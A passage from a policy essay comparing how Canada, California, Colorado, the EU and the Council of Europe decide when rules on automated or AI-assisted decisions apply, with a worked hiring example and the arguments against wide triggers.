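However, the directive is an internal government policy that does not bind companies or give citizens new rights to enforce in court. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes the directive's target as administrative decisions on services to outside clients, such as employment insurance and passports. Systems that support policy decisions are outside the directive's scope, according to a guide by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2024). The provinces run child protection and most welfare payments, so the directive would not cover a Canadian version of the teacher's call either.

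There is little public evidence on whether departments comply. According to the third review, the directive has made federal institutions more aware of responsible AI and inspired public bodies in other jurisdictions. It could have had both effects even if many departments neglected it. The fourth review also aimed to revise the rules, using literature reviews, legal scans and consultations. GCcollab wiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives a timetable for that review running to late spring 2025.

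Even with assessments published, compliance is hard to check, because a missing assessment may mean either that the department ignored the directive or that it concluded its system was out of scope. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing what systems the department uses. A complete public list of systems, including those a department considers exempt and a one-sentence reason for each, would be more useful than another revision of the questionnaire.

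### How California dropped "facilitate"

California's consumer privacy law requires the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on opting out of automated decision-making technology and on access to information about it. The agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* defined this technology broadly, including anything that processes personal information to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". This meant using the output as a key factor in a person's decision, such as when a manager relies mainly on a score.

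The agency formally proposed its rules in November 2024 and revised them heavily in spring 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The final definition covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

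As the agency defines it, "substantially replace" adds little to "replace" except decisions that a person approves without real scrutiny, although the phrase sounds like a compromise between the two sides. California's rule is therefore close to the Article 29 Working Party's reading of "solely", and California has no equivalent of the SCHUFA ruling to extend it.

Business groups had fought the earlier draft. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected among other things that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Cost was also a major issue. The agency's own economic assessment estimated the first-year cost of the November 2024 proposals at about $3.5 billion. That total also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so the cost of including the word "facilitate" cannot be determined from it.

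Some businesses warned that even the narrower draft could cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and software that calculates routine bonuses, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises the comments and the agency's replies. One commenter wanted the rules to cover only fully automated systems. The agency replied that the statute does not limit it to "solely" automated decisions.

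That answer means the agency believed it could lawfully keep a wider trigger and chose not to. Its first reason was that decisions without human involvement are a "higher-risk use" of the technology, and its second was that a narrower definition would simplify implementation for businesses "at this time". The evidence for the first reason is mixed, because people used scores well in the Colorado trial but handled advice badly in several experiments.

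Consumer and labour groups objected that the change would exempt influential systems when a person was only minimally involved. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, said the right to opt out now seemed to cover only decisions that fully replace a person's judgment. Other critics asked that reviewers have enough time and resources to disagree, not just the authority. The agency replied that analysing an output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". The rule itself sets no minimum time or resources, but a future claimant may be able to quote that reply against a business whose staff spend ten seconds on each file.

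Several commenters said employers in New York City had used minimal human involvement to get around a 2021 law on hiring software. The law requires employers to publish a bias audit if their software substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered and does not have to disclose its decision. New York's trigger is wider than California's, so wide wording alone would not have solved the problem.

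The critics also asked the agency both to restore a 2023 definition that covered assistance and to align its rule with the GDPR. These aims are slightly inconsistent, because aligning with Article 22 on the role of the human would point towards the narrow definition the critics opposed.

### Colorado's "substantial factor"

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. It defined "substantial factor" very broadly, as any factor that was generated by an AI system, assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The Act could therefore apply even if a loan officer who looked at an AI-generated score would have refused the loan without it, because the score could have changed the decision.

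The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. After the AI company x.AI filed a federal lawsuit, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It is due to apply from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the lawsuit could delay it.

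Critics said from the start that Colorado's 2024 Act was too broad, burdened businesses and left them unsure how to comply, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites pressure from outside the state, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that a bipartisan legislative committee recommended the changes and that the new bill had broad support from both parties.

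The replacement covers technology that "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision. This means it affects the outcome more than minimally, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending or limiting the options, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The law therefore still covers decision support. Legislators cut the duties much more than they narrowed the test for when those duties apply, and Goodwin lists impact assessments among the duties they removed.

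An organisation must give notice before it uses the technology for a consequential decision. If the result is adverse, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and to tell the person how to ask for meaningful human review. People can also have incorrect data corrected, but they cannot sue under the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 organisations must normally get 60 days to fix a violation, 葉 reports.

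The meaning of "more than minimal" was still in dispute in the autumn. In August the attorney general's office asked for views on "low" and "high" versions of the threshold. Its October draft included a presumption about when technology materially influences a decision. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption should be narrower. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. A presumption would help rejected applicants considerably, because they would not have to prove how someone else used a score.

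California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's Act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". An employer operating in both states might owe a rejected applicant an explanation in Denver and nothing in Los Angeles, even if the score and the recruiter were the same.

### A treaty right to the reasoning

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has included a broad right to an explanation in its modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+. The treaty keeps the word "solely" in its rule that people must have their views considered before a significant automated decision. But Article 9(1)(c) separately entitles people, on request, to "knowledge of the reasoning underlying data processing" when the results are applied to them, whatever role a human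 played and whether or not the effect is significant. Under the official commentary, for example, a borrower should learn the logic behind a credit score and not just the decision.

This is close to what OQ asked SCHUFA for, and to the old French right to know and contest the reasoning. The convention opened for signature in October 2018, but it needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and still had fewer in 2025. It would bind states, so a borrower's right would normally depend on how each country wrote it into national law.

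### One rejection under different triggers

Suppose a retail chain scores applicants for a store manager's job, and one woman gets 38 out of 100. The table shows whether each place's rules would cover a rejection, assuming that the chain operates there and that the rules are fully in force.

| What happened before the rejection | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
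| Nobody read her application, or a recruiter confirmed the result unread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter read it and gave the score a lot of weight | Possibly, after SCHUFA | Yes | No | Yes |
| A recruiter read it and gave the score very little weight | No | Unclear | No | Depends on the final threshold |
| No score, but a spreadsheet added up three interviewers' marks | No | No | No | Probably not |

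The wide triggers also have an uncertain boundary, in the third row. A decision is hardly "on the basis of" a score that the recruiter glanced at and dismissed, but the applicant cannot know that this happened. Uncertainty there does less harm, because if the chain wrongly denies her an explanation, she misses only the details of a score that barely counted. In the second row, under California's rule, she would learn nothing about a score that may have led to her rejection.

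### The case against wide triggers

Cost is the most common objection. In comments on Colorado's draft rules, Crenshaw complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate of the cost to businesses, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final text. Both points are reasonable. A business that learns the definition of "materially influence" in December is very unlikely to have its notices ready by January.

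The burden of a wide trigger depends mostly on what the law requires or prohibits when the trigger is met. Suppose the retail chain rejects 20,000 applicants a year with the help of a score. It has to write the notice only once. If 2% of those rejected ask for an explanation and each explanation takes 20 minutes, the chain spends about 133 hours a year on them. If the law instead required someone to review every rejection for five minutes, the reviews would take nearly 1,700 hours. These numbers are invented, but legislators can probably use a wide trigger more easily for notices and explanations than for reviews or prohibitions.

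Fixed costs are a stronger objection. A dental practice that hires two people a year through an online platform cannot explain the platform's ranking, and an impact assessment might cost it more than the hiring did. Colorado's Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to give the businesses that use their systems documentation of the systems' intended uses, limits and training data. Dropping the impact assessment requirement was probably right for the dental practice, but the cost to small businesses is a poor reason to exempt a national chain or a large insurer.

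Another objection is that wide wording covers trivial tools. Read literally, it includes calculators and search boxes, because both assist decisions. Notices about all of them would make people even more likely to ignore the one about a risk score. Legislators usually respond with a list of exclusions. Colorado's list includes calculators, databases and antivirus software.

Such lists do not work well on their own, because the same tool can be trivial in one decision and decisive in another. An earlier Californian draft illustrated this with an example that the final text omits, as the National Law Review notes. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to analyse the traits of its best managers, then promotes the junior staff who share them, the spreadsheet has replaced the employer's judgment about who deserves promotion. A spreadsheet that only adds up colleagues' ratings of each candidate leaves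 the judging to people. California's final rule excludes spreadsheets and calculators unless they replace human decision-making. A wider law could similarly exclude ordinary tools unless they evaluate or rank people.

The most important objection to duties on AI-assisted decisions is that they may discourage people from using tools that help. If a county must explain every decision it made with a score but none it made without one, the easiest way to avoid the work is to stop using the score. More children might then be injured in a county like the one in the Colorado trial, and an employer that gave up a fair hiring system might make more biased decisions.

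This would be a strong argument against banning decision support or burdening it heavily. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a letter to mention the score, because a team that finds the score useful in a difficult case has good reason to keep it. There is no good evidence that notice and explanation duties have led organisations to abandon useful tools, though few wide rules have been in force long enough to tell. A narrow trigger also changes behaviour, by rewarding organisations that add a reviewer with little to do.

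The argument does expose an awkward feature of all these laws. A jobseeker rejected on a recruiter's hunch may have lost just as much as one rejected after the recruiter saw a score, but only the second can ask for an explanation. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act avoids this by attaching the duty to the refusal itself. A lender that turns down an application must state its specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, whether a loan officer, a formula or both made the decision. The lender therefore can't avoid the duty by adding a reviewer or dropping its software. The applicant may still not learn that a score was involved, or how it was calculated, so a duty to give reasons works best alongside a duty to disclose the tool.
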